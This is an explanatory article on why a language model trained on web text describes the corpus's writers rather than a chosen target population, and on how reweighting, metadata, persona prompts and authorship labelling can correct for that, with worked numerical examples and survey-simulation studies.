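# Making a text predictor describe a chosen population: reweighting, metadata tags and population prompts

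## What population a text predictor describes by default

A text predictor is a language model used to assign a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Developers build one by adjusting a computer program until it accurately predicts a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. The corpus reflects the opinions and habits of many writers, so a researcher can prompt the predictor for what some group of people would say without interviewing anybody. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), for example, researchers tested how closely language-model agents reproduce people's attitudes to retirement.

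The target population is the group the researcher wants to describe, such as the adults of one country this year. The predictor learns from a different group, the corpus population, which is the mix of people and documents behind the training text, weighted by how often they appear in it. Suppose older adults make up half of the target population, and 70% of older adults and 30% of younger adults would answer yes to some question. Then 50% of the target population would answer yes. Suppose also that the corpus contains 1,000 documents in which someone answers the question, and older adults wrote only 50 of them. If the writers in each age group answer yes at the same rate as the rest of their group, the corpus contains 35 yes answers from older adults and 285 from younger adults, or 320 in total. A predictor that has learned this corpus perfectly will put the share of yes answers at 32% instead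 of the true 50%.

### Why training reproduces the frequencies of the corpus

Training software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty for that step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The sum of these penalties over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this loss as small as possible.

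The 1,000 documents show where this leads. Imagine that they all run identically up to the word "agree" or "disagree", and that the model puts probability q on "agree". The average penalty at that word is

L(q) = −0.32 ln q − 0.68 ln(1 − q),

which reaches its minimum where 0.32/q = 0.68/(1 − q), that is, at q = 0.32. The penalty there is 0.627. At q = 0.5, the correct figure for the population, it is 0.693. A model that started out with the right answer about the population would therefore lose it in training, because the loss refers only to the documents.

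The same holds for whole distributions, because cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution lies from that of the data and is zero only when the two coincide. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives this identity and adds that the learned probabilities suit a task when the training data represent that task. In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) separate the source distribution, which produced the training data, from a target distribution that the user may care about, and observe that pretraining on text estimates the source. They illustrate this with a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour.

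No real model matches its training distribution exactly, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the expected error rate is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the corpus. If that share is 20%, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

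There is still good reason to expect the frequencies to be roughly right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training should already have removed any mismatch that is easy to correct. For example, if a model is 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on that class would reduce the loss. They tested this in over 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by drawing 50 answers to each question and comparing the share of the most common answer with its accuracy. The two roughly matched for nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, provided that the models answered directly, without first writing out a chain of reasoning.

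This is indirect evidence about opinions, since the questions were trivia and mathematics with a correct answer. Calibration is also a weaker property than matching the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of the language passes their calibration check if it gives every string the same probability. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for any particular set of questions assumes that such questions form a reasonably sized part of the training distribution. That assumption is least safe for a group that wrote 50 documents in 1,000.

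### The data-collection procedure as a camera

If the model matches its data, the population it describes depends on how that data was produced. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build on an older thought experiment about a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals a diamond and covers the lens with a screen that still shows it, the prediction doesn't change, because the model predicts only the camera's images. They argue that a language model also has a camera, which is the whole process that leads from the world to the text people put on the internet and then, through scraping and filtering, to the tokens in the training corpus.

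If the process that collected the training data could not have recorded something, the model's output cannot reflect it, however capable the model is. A prompt can also only condition on observations. A user who writes "New York Times" above a prompt is asking for text that tends to follow those words, which is not quite the same as text that the newspaper printed. Even a web address attached to a document is only an observation, and somebody may have faked or mislabelled it.

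Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a good enough predictor must model the world that produces its data, including the parts that never appear in the data, since those parts affect what appears next. If so, a predictor might hold a fair amount of information about people who never write, gathered from census tables or newspaper reports, while its default output still follows the people who do. Hubinger and colleagues present this as one of several plausible accounts of current models. Another is that the models are loose collections of heuristics. On any of these accounts, the default output follows the people who write, because the training loss measures how well the model predicts their text.

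### From a person's opinion to a training document

An opinion becomes training text only if its holder can write it down, chooses to, and publishes it. A crawler must then collect the page, and the page must pass the developers' filters and end up in the sample they train on.

Some people are missing from internet text because they lack the ability or access to write online. *Synthetic social data* (2025) lists rural people, people on low incomes and people who did not grow up with digital technology as groups that internet text may under-represent. Few of the people who could write online do so publicly, and those who do choose their subjects. Someone with a mild opinion about pensions, for example, has little reason to post it. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* treats this selection of writers and subjects as a fundamental limit on simulated respondents.

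Publication favours institutions over individuals. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creator, and classified 7.7 million as belonging to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. Most of the sites it could locate were from the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because it kept only English pages. Crawling then determines the mix of languages and sites. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, was 42.08% English in a late-2025 release, with Russian next at 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). The archive's three most represented domains were Blogspot, WordPress and Wikipedia.

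Filtering is the best-measured step because researchers can rerun the filters. Lucy and colleagues applied ten of them to pages from the websites in their study. One filter, a set of rules that developers of several well-known models used, drops documents based on features such as length, repetition and symbol frequency. It removed 47% of the pages in a cluster of sites about women's fashion and 19% of those in a cluster about law. Removal rates varied less by region, from about 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

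In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked at African American Language, a variety of English, in 12 corpora. A classifier identified 0.007% of documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, as African American Language. The developers of C4, another open corpus, removed pages that contained any term on a block list, which shrank the corpus by roughly 8% and the identified African American Language documents by about 37%. Of 16 automated filters tested on web text, 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with White Americans. The classifier is crude, and native speakers who checked a sample found no features of the variety in more than half of the texts. Filters also don't explain everything. Most of them rated transcripts of natural conversation above song lyrics and social media posts, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues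 suspect that the choice of sources matters more.

The last step is sampling, in which some developers draw documents at random with a probability that depends on a quality score. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, scoring documents by their resemblance to reference texts including Wikipedia and books. Most developers also delete duplicates, so a statement that ten thousand people copied and posted may count only once.

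### Text that survived every step

Let S = 1 mark a text that survived all six steps and S = 0 one that did not. What a user wants is P(text), the distribution of what the target population would write if everybody answered and nothing went missing. What training delivers is P(text given S = 1). Bayes' rule connects them:

P(text | S = 1) = P(text) × P(S = 1 | text) / P(S = 1).

The mix of texts in a corpus matches the mix people wrote when every text has the same chance of survival. Otherwise, texts that survive more easily are overrepresented. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022) applies notation from causal statistics to language models, with S marking selection into the dataset. McMilin notes that a model trained on selected data to predict an outcome Y from a context X learns P(Y | X, S) instead of P(Y | X). Assembling a dataset is enough to impose the condition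 S = 1, as *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) also explains, so the condition applies even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

In the example, the two age groups are equally large, but the younger one left 950 documents and the older one 50, so a younger adult's opinion was 19 times as likely to survive. Moderate differences at each step are enough to produce this gap. If older adults passed each of the six steps at about 61% of the younger rate, their overall chance would be about one nineteenth of the younger group's (0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05). Collecting a million documents the same way, instead of a thousand, would make the predictor's estimate more precise but leave it at 32%.

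Selection can also create patterns that the population does not have. Men and women are equally common in every decade, but McMilin suggests that the people whose lives reach Wikipedia may be more heavily male the further back one goes. In a simulation, she generated two unrelated quantities, kept only the roughly 5% of cases in which their sum was high, and found that the two were correlated in those cases. She then gave language models sentences such as "In 1953, [MASK] was a teenager", where [MASK] hides a pronoun, and found that the date shifted the probability of a female or male pronoun. The effect changed relatively little across models that differed in size by more than three orders of magnitude, from BERT-base, a small early model, to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. Similar effects in larger models are what one would expect if the cause lies in the data, but McMilin could not inspect the training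 data, so selection remains her hypothesis about where the correlation comes from.

### Base models and post-trained models

All of this describes a base model, which has been trained only to predict its corpus. Most people use a post-trained model, which developers have trained further to act as an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers keep the cross-entropy loss but switch the training data to instructions paired with helpful responses, so the model now approaches the frequencies of those curated responses. In preference tuning, they build a reward from human judgements of the model's outputs and train the model to score highly on it.

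Wagner and Abend explain that, in the simplest setting, a model maximizes its reward by putting all probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the reward favours the most likely answer in the example, the model will say "disagree" nearly every time, and a researcher who counts its answers will find agreement close to 0%, further from the truth than the base model's 32%.

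Nakkiran and colleagues found many post-trained models miscalibrated, typically overconfident. In one family derived from the open model Mistral-7B, the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference tuning. Post-training also changes style. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), researchers had models generate a counterpart to a standard corpus of human English, and the phrase "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words, compared with 7 in the human texts. It came mainly from instruction-tuned models and was rare or absent in base models. The suggested cause is that developers tune models on text from other models. So a post-trained model's answers partly reflect raters and the writers of sample responses, and some of its phrasing may come from other models.

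### Where one can intervene

A developer who can label documents by older writers can give them larger importance weights, so that each counts for more in training. Developers can also tag documents with details such as source or date, so that a user can later ask for text of that kind. Someone with access only to the finished model can describe the target population in the prompt. If the corpus has too little text from a group, developers can collect more from its members or generate it with a model. A researcher can also ask a small sample of real people the same question, measure how far the model's answer is from theirs, and correct the estimate by that amount.

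## Choosing the target population and the quantity to predict

Each of these corrections moves the predictor towards a target, so the researcher has to choose the target first. The question "What do older adults think about pensions?" leaves open the country, the year, the age at which someone counts as older, and whether a person who posts every day should count more than a person who posts once. If the researcher doesn't specify these, the answer will depend on the model's defaults. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research in which vague prompts led models to write mostly about majority groups.

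Asking for a "representative" answer doesn't help much, because the word has several meanings. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) found that people who build text collections use it in ten senses, including a miniature of the population, a set of typical cases and simple praise for the data. They conclude that the word must be defined for each context before anyone can evaluate a sample.

### Drawing the boundary

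Corpus linguists, who collect texts to study language, had to choose target populations long before language models existed. In a 1993 article excerpted in the teaching unit *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Douglas Biber argues that a full definition of the population matters more than sample size, because without one nobody can check what the sample represents. He points to the Brown and LOB corpora, whose compilers defined their targets as all English texts published in 1961 in the United States and the United Kingdom respectively.

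The compilers also needed a list to draw texts from, called a sampling frame. For LOB they used a national bibliography and a press guide. For Brown they used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, which Biber considers less representative but still well defined.

A census or an electoral register can serve the same purpose for a population of people, but web text has no equivalent. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) notes, for example, that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. A researcher who used it to study "what people in this country post online" would miss a large part of that target.

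### Counting people, documents, tokens or readers

In the earlier example, 70% of older adults and 30% of younger adults would answer yes. Suppose that older adults published a quarter of the documents that answer the question, and that crawling and filtering cut their share to 5%, or 50 of the 1,000 in the corpus. On average, their documents are twice as long as those of younger adults but have a third as many readers. Older adults then account for 50% of people, 25% of published documents, 40% of the tokens in those documents and 10% of their readings.

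A document's importance weight is its group's share of the target divided by its group's share of the corpus, so the weights depend on which of these the researcher counts.

| What counts once | Older adults' share of the target | Weight on an older adult's document | Weight on a younger adult's document | Estimated share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document in the corpus (no correction) | 5% | 1 | 1 | 32% |
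| A person | 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 50% |
| A published document | 25% | 5 | 0.79 | 40% |
| A token | 40% | 8 | 0.63 | 46% |
| A reading | 10% | 2 | 0.95 | 34% |

Every estimate in the last column is right for some purpose. Someone forecasting a referendum should count people, while someone studying what a typical reader comes across should count readings. Older adults write less than younger ones. A researcher who counts people treats this as a distortion, while one who counts published documents treats it as part of what they want to describe and corrects only for what happened after publication.

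The figures assume that document length, readership and frequency of writing are unrelated to opinion within an age group. If one younger adult wrote 40 of the 950 documents and disagreed with most younger people, giving each document a weight of 0.53 would count that person's opinion 40 times. To count it once, the researcher would need to know that the documents shared an author and give each one a fortieth of that weight.

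The same issue comes up in causal statistics, where researchers estimate the average effect of a treatment over some population. Let f(x) be the distribution of people's characteristics x in the data and h(x) the weight given to people with those characteristics. The weighted average of a quantity τ(x) is then

τ_h = ∫ τ(x) h(x) f(x) dx / ∫ h(x) f(x) dx.

*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) notes that each choice of h defines a different target population. So anyone who weights a corpus has chosen a target, even if the weights came from a quality score and nobody wrote the target down. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) describes a medical case in which one dataset yields a series of imitated trials. It compares three populations, formed by counting every patient record once, counting every trial equally, or using only the population at the outset.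 The average of one time variable ranged from 8.66 to 9.60 days across them.

Text may have no natural unit. Atkins, Clear and Ostler, in a 1992 article also excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, ask whether to sample words, sentences or whole texts and find no obvious answer. They also distinguish the language people produce from the language they receive. Counting what people receive gives enormous weight to a few writers with mass audiences, and they say most linguists would not accept tabloid newspapers as a record of how any individual reader writes or speaks. According to a corpus-building guide from AHDS, a British data service for the arts and humanities, an unlimited population has no "correct proportions". A population of people is finite, though, so it does have correct proportions if each person counts equally.

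### Texts, answers and facts

Describing a group can mean predicting the text its members write, the answers they would give if asked, or facts about them such as their average income. Suppose that 20 of every 100 older adults are unhappy with their pension and each write four posts a year about it, while the other 80 write one each. Half of the 160 posts then come from unhappy people. A predictor that has learned these posts perfectly will still be wrong about a survey, in which 20% would say they are unhappy.

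Weighting documents by age doesn't change this, because every author in the example is an older adult. Giving each post from an unhappy person a quarter of the weight would correct the estimate to 20%, but the model would then predict complaints in a fifth of posts, when they make up half.

Facts about a population are a separate case because a model may have learned them from official tables. Changing the mix of authors would change the posts it imitates but might not change its figure for the average pension. People can also be wrong about themselves, so a model that reproduces survey answers exactly will reproduce their mistakes about things like last year's earnings.

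Tests of language models usually cover only one of these things. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. It leaves out questions that call for actual experience or objective knowledge and keeps 144 about opinions. A high score on those questions is evidence about stated opinions, not about facts or writing.

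The researcher also has to decide which summary of the answers to predict. In surveys in Bangladesh, the share of people who said army rule was a "very bad" way to govern fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. A test that scored only the most common answer would have shown no change. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, found that the most common answer stayed the same for 68.2% of the questions on which a country's opinions had shifted.

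*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work in which models came close to survey averages but missed much of the range of opinion and its links to demographic characteristics. Matching the full distribution for each question may still not be enough if the researcher cares how answers go together, so Williams, Weeber and colleagues also test the correlations between answers in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. If half of a population agrees with each of two statements, the share that agrees with both is 50% when they are the same people and 25% when the answers are unrelated, so a model can get each question right and still be wrong by a factor of two about the combination.

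### Studies that name no population

Published research often doesn't state its target. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 211 papers on language models and demographic groups that were available before December 2024. Of these, 29% concluded that the models represent the people in question, 34% that they do so in part and 32% that they don't. The remaining 5% gave no conclusion.

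Seventy-five of the papers (36%) defined no target population, and 45% of those reached a positive conclusion, compared with about one in five of the papers that did define one. The share with a positive conclusion was 22% among papers explicitly about the United States and 11% among the nine about the whole world. These percentages imply that about 34 of the 61 positive papers defined no target population.

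Part of this gap comes from how Sen and colleagues classified papers. Many papers with no target population tested methods for reducing bias, and the reviewers counted a successful method as a positive conclusion. Saying that a method reduced bias is a weaker claim than saying that a model matches a population. But the papers are no easier to use, because a reader still can't tell for whom the bias went down.

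Positive papers also gave less detail about subgroups, with 30% reporting only an overall result, against 10% of the negative papers. Of those that claimed models represent racial groups, 47% didn't list the groups, compared with 9% of the papers that found no representativeness. For gender, 35% of the positive papers didn't list the categories. Few papers of any kind covered marginalised groups. Of all 211, 22% included a gender category other than male and female, and 35% included more racial groups than the few most studies use.

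A model's average error can be low even when its error for a small group is high. If a model is off by 2 percentage points for 95% of a population and by 30 points for the other 5%, its average error is 3.4 points. Sen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each subgroup and adding the target population to the checklists that journals and model developers already use.

Sen and colleagues also found that studies disagreed partly because they measured different things. One early study had a model predict votes by choosing from fixed answers and concluded that it could simulate Americans. Two others asked for free text about a similar population and found stereotypes and caricatures. The studies also used different models and prompts, so the answer format is only one possible cause of the disagreement. Two attempts to replicate the early study, which added measures of how much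 the answers varied, had negative results.

Benchmarks can also leave the target population unstated. MMLU, a widely used test, includes a task on whether an action is morally wrong, and Stoltz and colleagues ask according to whom. The answer key seems to rest on agreement among five to seven crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, with ten in India added later.

### The date of the target

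Opinions change, so a target population needs a date. Suppose that 40% of a country agreed with some statement in 2019 and 60% agreed in 2025, and that a model was trained on text that is 30% from 2019 and 70% from 2025. Even if the writers matched the population in both years, the model would predict 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54% agreement. A researcher who compares this with a 2019 survey will see an error of 14 points and may attribute it to unrepresentative writers. Subtracting those 14 points from a prediction about 2025 would give 40% when the true figure is 60%, a much larger error than the uncorrected 54%.

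Saha and colleagues tested how well models distinguish opinion in different years. They assembled 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022, each covering the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year. Six models, including GPT-5.4, predicted the percentage of people who would choose each answer. When the prompt named no year, the prediction was closest to the newest survey in only 46–48% of cases. When the prompt named the year, the predictions for the earlier and later years were both closer to the same survey in 80–87% of pairs in which opinion had changed noticeably.

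On average, adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. It improved 20–44% of predictions, depending on the model, and worsened a similar share. But it helped all six models when opinion had changed a lot and the prompt asked about the earlier year. Saha and colleagues had already dropped the quarter of question-country pairs on which each model did worst, so poor knowledge of a country is unlikely to be the main explanation.

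By contrast, Liu and colleagues used 75 questions that appeared in three successive rounds of the World Values Survey and found that models agree best with contemporary opinion. Both results can hold, because average agreement can be highest for the latest round even if an older round fits best on more than half of the questions.

A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to the period the model describes. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) used German surveys from 2021 and 2025 to test models on opinions from before and after their training data ended. The researchers warn that stated cutoffs can differ from effective ones. One model had no documented cutoff, so they used its release date as the latest possible cutoff.

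### Writing the target down

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) recommends that people who ask a language model to build a statistical predictor first state the quantity of interest, even if nobody can observe it directly, and then explain which data can stand in for it and under what assumptions. For the pension example, the quantity might be "the percentage of people aged 65 or over living in Canada in 2022 who would choose each of four answers to this question, with each person counting once". The stand-in might be a 2022 survey, on the assumption that people who declined to take part would have answered like participants of the same age, sex and region.

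A usable target statement covers the following points:

1. **People.** Who belongs, who doesn't, and which subgroups need their own results.
2. **Place and date.** The country or region and the year, along with the model's training cutoff if the developer gives one.
3. **Unit.** Whether each person, document, token or reading counts once.
4. **Quantity.** Texts, answers or facts. For answers, the exact question and response options.
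5. **Summary.** An average, a full distribution, or the way answers to several questions go together.
6. **Evidence.** The records that stand in for the target, whom they miss, and the assumption that connects them to everyone else. Two tests can differ here even with the same survey: Liu and colleagues counted respondents as they came, while Saha and colleagues applied the survey's weights to match each country's population.
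7. **Reason for using a model.** Why the researcher can't simply ask the people concerned. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) puts this question before all others and urges particular care with vulnerable and hard-to-reach groups, whom simulated answers could end up excluding from research.

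## Telling text written by a group from text written about it

A researcher who wants older adults to count as half of the target has to know which documents older adults wrote. This was given in the examples so far, but a crawler saves little more than a page's address and text, and Lucy and colleagues note that crawled pages carry no consistent information about the people behind them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the origins of training data as layered and opaque because developers combine many sources into collections of trillions of tokens.

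The text does mention groups, but a sentence with the words "blind person" in it may come from a blind writer, a relative, a doctor or a novelist. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written text about a group.

Suppose that in 10 of the 50 documents by older adults the writer mentions being a pensioner, and that the answer is yes in 7 of those 10. Suppose also that younger writers describe what pensioners think in another 40 documents, and that the pensioner answers yes in 38 of them. A user who asks the predictor to answer as a pensioner is conditioning on that word, which occurs in 50 documents, 45 of them with a yes answer. The predictor will therefore answer yes 90% of the time, when the true figure for older adults is 70%.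 The other 40 documents by older adults don't affect the result because they never mention age.

The size of this error depends on who talks about the group. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race because they see it as the norm, so a mention of someone's Whiteness is more likely to come from somebody else. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision may face a similar problem because outsiders often discuss them.

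### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

To test whether models reproduce the outsiders' version, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, combinations of the two, age or disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves. Others answered as they imagined a member of another group would, for example a White person writing as a Black person. The researchers then asked four 2023 models (Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) the same questions, told them to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers per question for each persona.

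They checked whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations. There is no agreed way to measure similarity between free texts, so they used six measures. Two measured word overlap, two compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, and two compared the answers after converting each to a score on a five-point scale. They first deleted explicit identity words, so that an answer wouldn't count as similar just because it named the group. Applying the six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per question.

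One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The White persona's answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, the impaired-vision persona's in 18, and the non-binary persona's in 16. The researchers also asked two political questions per identity, on topics where survey data show that identity matters most. The imitations were closer in 32 of 48 comparisons for the non-binary persona, 27 each for impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for the White persona. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

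A third set of questions, which asked whether a message was toxic or asked for a more positive version of a text, showed no such effect. Identity made very little difference to the answers, so confusing members with outsiders may not matter much for annotation work of this kind.

The six measures score the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is much weaker evidence than 23 successes in 24 independent tests. The comparisons show only which of two human samples is nearer to the model, and a model could be far from both. Because Wang and colleagues did not trace the answers back to training documents, their account of who mentions whom remains a hypothesis. All four models were also post-trained, which could have affected the results.

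If group labels fail because they occur often in outsiders' text, a cue that accompanies members' own text should work better. Authors often sign what they write, so Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names for each of four groups. The answers for Black men and Black women often moved towards those of real members, though not all the way, and there were exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. The names helped less for White men and women. Names don't indicate eyesight and usually don't show that a person is non-binary, so this method can't be used for two of the groups with the highest counts.

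### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, but two studies come close. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, gave five newer open models personas for 15 combinations of race and gender. When the prompt used a surname or an interview format instead of an explicit label, the models' self-descriptions contained fewer words that set the group apart from White or male personas. Explicit labels also led some models to describe Hispanic personas in a language other than English, even though the prompts were in English, and using surnames almost eliminated this.

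Using surnames instead of labels did not bring the best-performing model closer to real survey answers. Its average distance from the actual group's answers was 0.14 with surnames and between 0.12 and 0.14 with labels, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Models also mistook some surnames common among Black Americans for those of people living in France. So names seem to reduce caricature in free text without making the predicted opinions more accurate.

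*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models answer as members of a group do or as outsiders imagine they do. It used supporters of the two main US parties, who see their own party very differently from how their opponents see it. In a survey on traits such as morality and intelligence, Democrats rated Democrats 1.63 points higher on average than Republicans rated them. Five base models, prompted with a list of demographic facts that included party, reproduced 3% to 42% of this gap. When the prompt instead contained a long, interview-style life story in the first person, the same models reproduced 43% to 77%.

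These were base models, so post-training can't explain the weak effect of the labels. A first-person life story may work better because it resembles what members write about themselves. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to depth and coherence, and in one model they found that using longer stories and removing contradictory ones both reduced the error. But language models wrote the life stories, so this method doesn't show which documents in a corpus came from members. Simple quality ratings don't show this either. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that human answers scored higher than model answers in every category of Bangladeshi persona, but that could happen whether the models had learned from members or from outsiders.

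### When the text itself looks like the group's

A distinctive variety of language might be a better sign of authorship than a mention of the group, because outsiders would have to imitate it. Deas and colleagues found little text this way when they looked for African American Language. Their classifier, which other researchers had built from Twitter posts, assigned at most 0.18% of any corpus to the variety, and only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps mainly educational pages.

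Three native speakers with a background in linguistics then judged 1,054 texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts with a classifier score between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those with a score above 0.9. Raising the threshold, which normally gives a cleaner set, therefore makes this one worse. Many of the wrongly chosen documents were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A classifier that relies on vocabulary probably gives very high scores to pages that contain nothing else.

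Many of the confirmed texts didn't come from the community either. The annotators thought 51% of them were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and doubted that a human had written 70% of those. The rest included social media ads in which companies used the style and forum posts that exaggerated it. Some texts were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole. Song lyrics were another source of error. About 12% of the documents chosen from C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, and nearly 15% did before C4's developers applied their block list. Native speakers may have written many of those lyrics, but lyrics are a poor guide to how the same people would answer a survey or write an email.

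These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the chosen text native speakers wrote. C4 had about 60,000 documents with a score above 0.5. If the confirmed share in each score band holds for all of them, 42% contain features of African American Language. If native speakers wrote about half of those, they wrote about a fifth of the 60,000.

### Why a good classifier fails on a rare group

If a group is small, even a much better classifier could flag mostly other people's documents. Suppose a group wrote 1,000 of a million documents (0.1%), and a classifier flags 90% of the group's documents (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the other documents unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 900 of the group's documents and 9,990 of the other 999,000, so only 8.3% of the 10,890 flagged documents would be the group's.

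This share is the classifier's precision. If π is the group's share of the corpus, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)).

The same classifier would have a precision of 91% for a group that wrote 10% of the corpus. For the group that wrote 0.1%, even 50% precision would require a specificity of 99.91%.

Suppose that a developer gives each flagged document a weight of 10 to make the group count for more. The group's share of the total weight rises from 0.1% to 0.83%, but the share of the wrongly flagged documents rises from 1% to 9.1%, because eleven twelfths of the added weight goes to other people's text. The wrongly flagged documents also tend to resemble the group's, as imitations and lyrics pages do, so upweighting may strengthen the outsiders' version of the group.

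The flagged set also gives a poor estimate of what the group thinks. If 70% of the group's documents say yes and 30% of the wrongly flagged documents do, then about 33% of the flagged set says yes (0.083 × 70 + 0.917 × 30). A researcher who knows the precision and the 30% figure can work back to 70%, but only by dividing by 0.083, which multiplies any error in the measured share by about 12. If that share were one point too high, the estimate for the group would be 82%.

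Measuring precision takes little work if someone can recognise the group's text. In a random sample of 200 flagged documents, a reader would find about 17 by members and know that precision was low. Measuring sensitivity is much harder because the 100 members' documents that the classifier missed are scattered among 989,110 unflagged ones. A reader would have to go through nearly 10,000 on average to find one.

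### Filters that remove a group's own text

Labels can't recover text that a filter has already deleted. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream English, but this result depends on the same weak classifier. The test used texts from another web collection that the classifier had scored at 0.8 or higher. In C4, annotators had confirmed no more than 31% of texts in that range as African American Language. If the same was true of the other collection, the filters were partly rejecting lists of search terms, as a quality filter should. A separate test on transcripts, tweets and lyrics included no mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two differently.

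Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. One of these filters, C4's block list, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. This percentage may not hold for filtered text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

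The audit looked at mentions, so it can't show how much of the lost text transgender people wrote. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work on group members' writing, which found that automated detectors misclassified slurs that queer speakers have reclaimed. Some detectors also did worst on text by the communities they were meant to protect.

Filters that keep only English pages can have a similar effect. Lucy and colleagues found that one such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site linked to Eastern Asia as from one linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and in others the filter misclassified names of people and places as foreign text. The passages that get these pages removed are often the ones that show where the writer comes from. A developer who labels documents before filtering, rather than after, can at least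 compare removal rates across groups.

### Identifying authors directly

Lucy and colleagues relied on what website owners say about themselves instead of inferring authorship from style. They found an occupation or other social role on 77.7% of the "about" pages that belonged to individuals. They also assigned a country to 63.2% of all the sites, compared with 10.4% for a method that uses web address endings such as .uk. In a check by hand, 91.0% of the country labels were right. A first-person statement such as "I am a teacher" is much less likely to produce a false match than a similar writing style is.

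However, Lucy and colleagues did not try to extract race or gender, because few pages state them and a mistake would mislabel a real person. People who don't describe themselves stay unlabelled, and they may differ from those who do. If White people rarely mention their race, labelling by self-description will miss most of them.

These pages are public, but their owners didn't write them so that strangers could sort them by identity. Lucy and colleagues ask users of their data to keep personally identifiable information out of generative models, publish only aggregate results and paraphrase quotations. They add that some authors may not want their text in training data. A developer could use a site owner's self-description to weight the site's other pages, then leave the description out of the corpus. This partly answers the privacy objection, but the owner still hasn't agreed to the use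 of those pages.

Asking writers who they are gives a more reliable label and lets them refuse. Wang and colleagues recruited writers through a platform and paid them $12 an hour. The cost limits the amount of text, and the researchers could include only groups with enough people on the platform. Researchers can sometimes identify a group of writers through an institution, without questioning each of them. An earlier study of high school newspapers, described by Lucy and colleagues, linked text to the area around each school and found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

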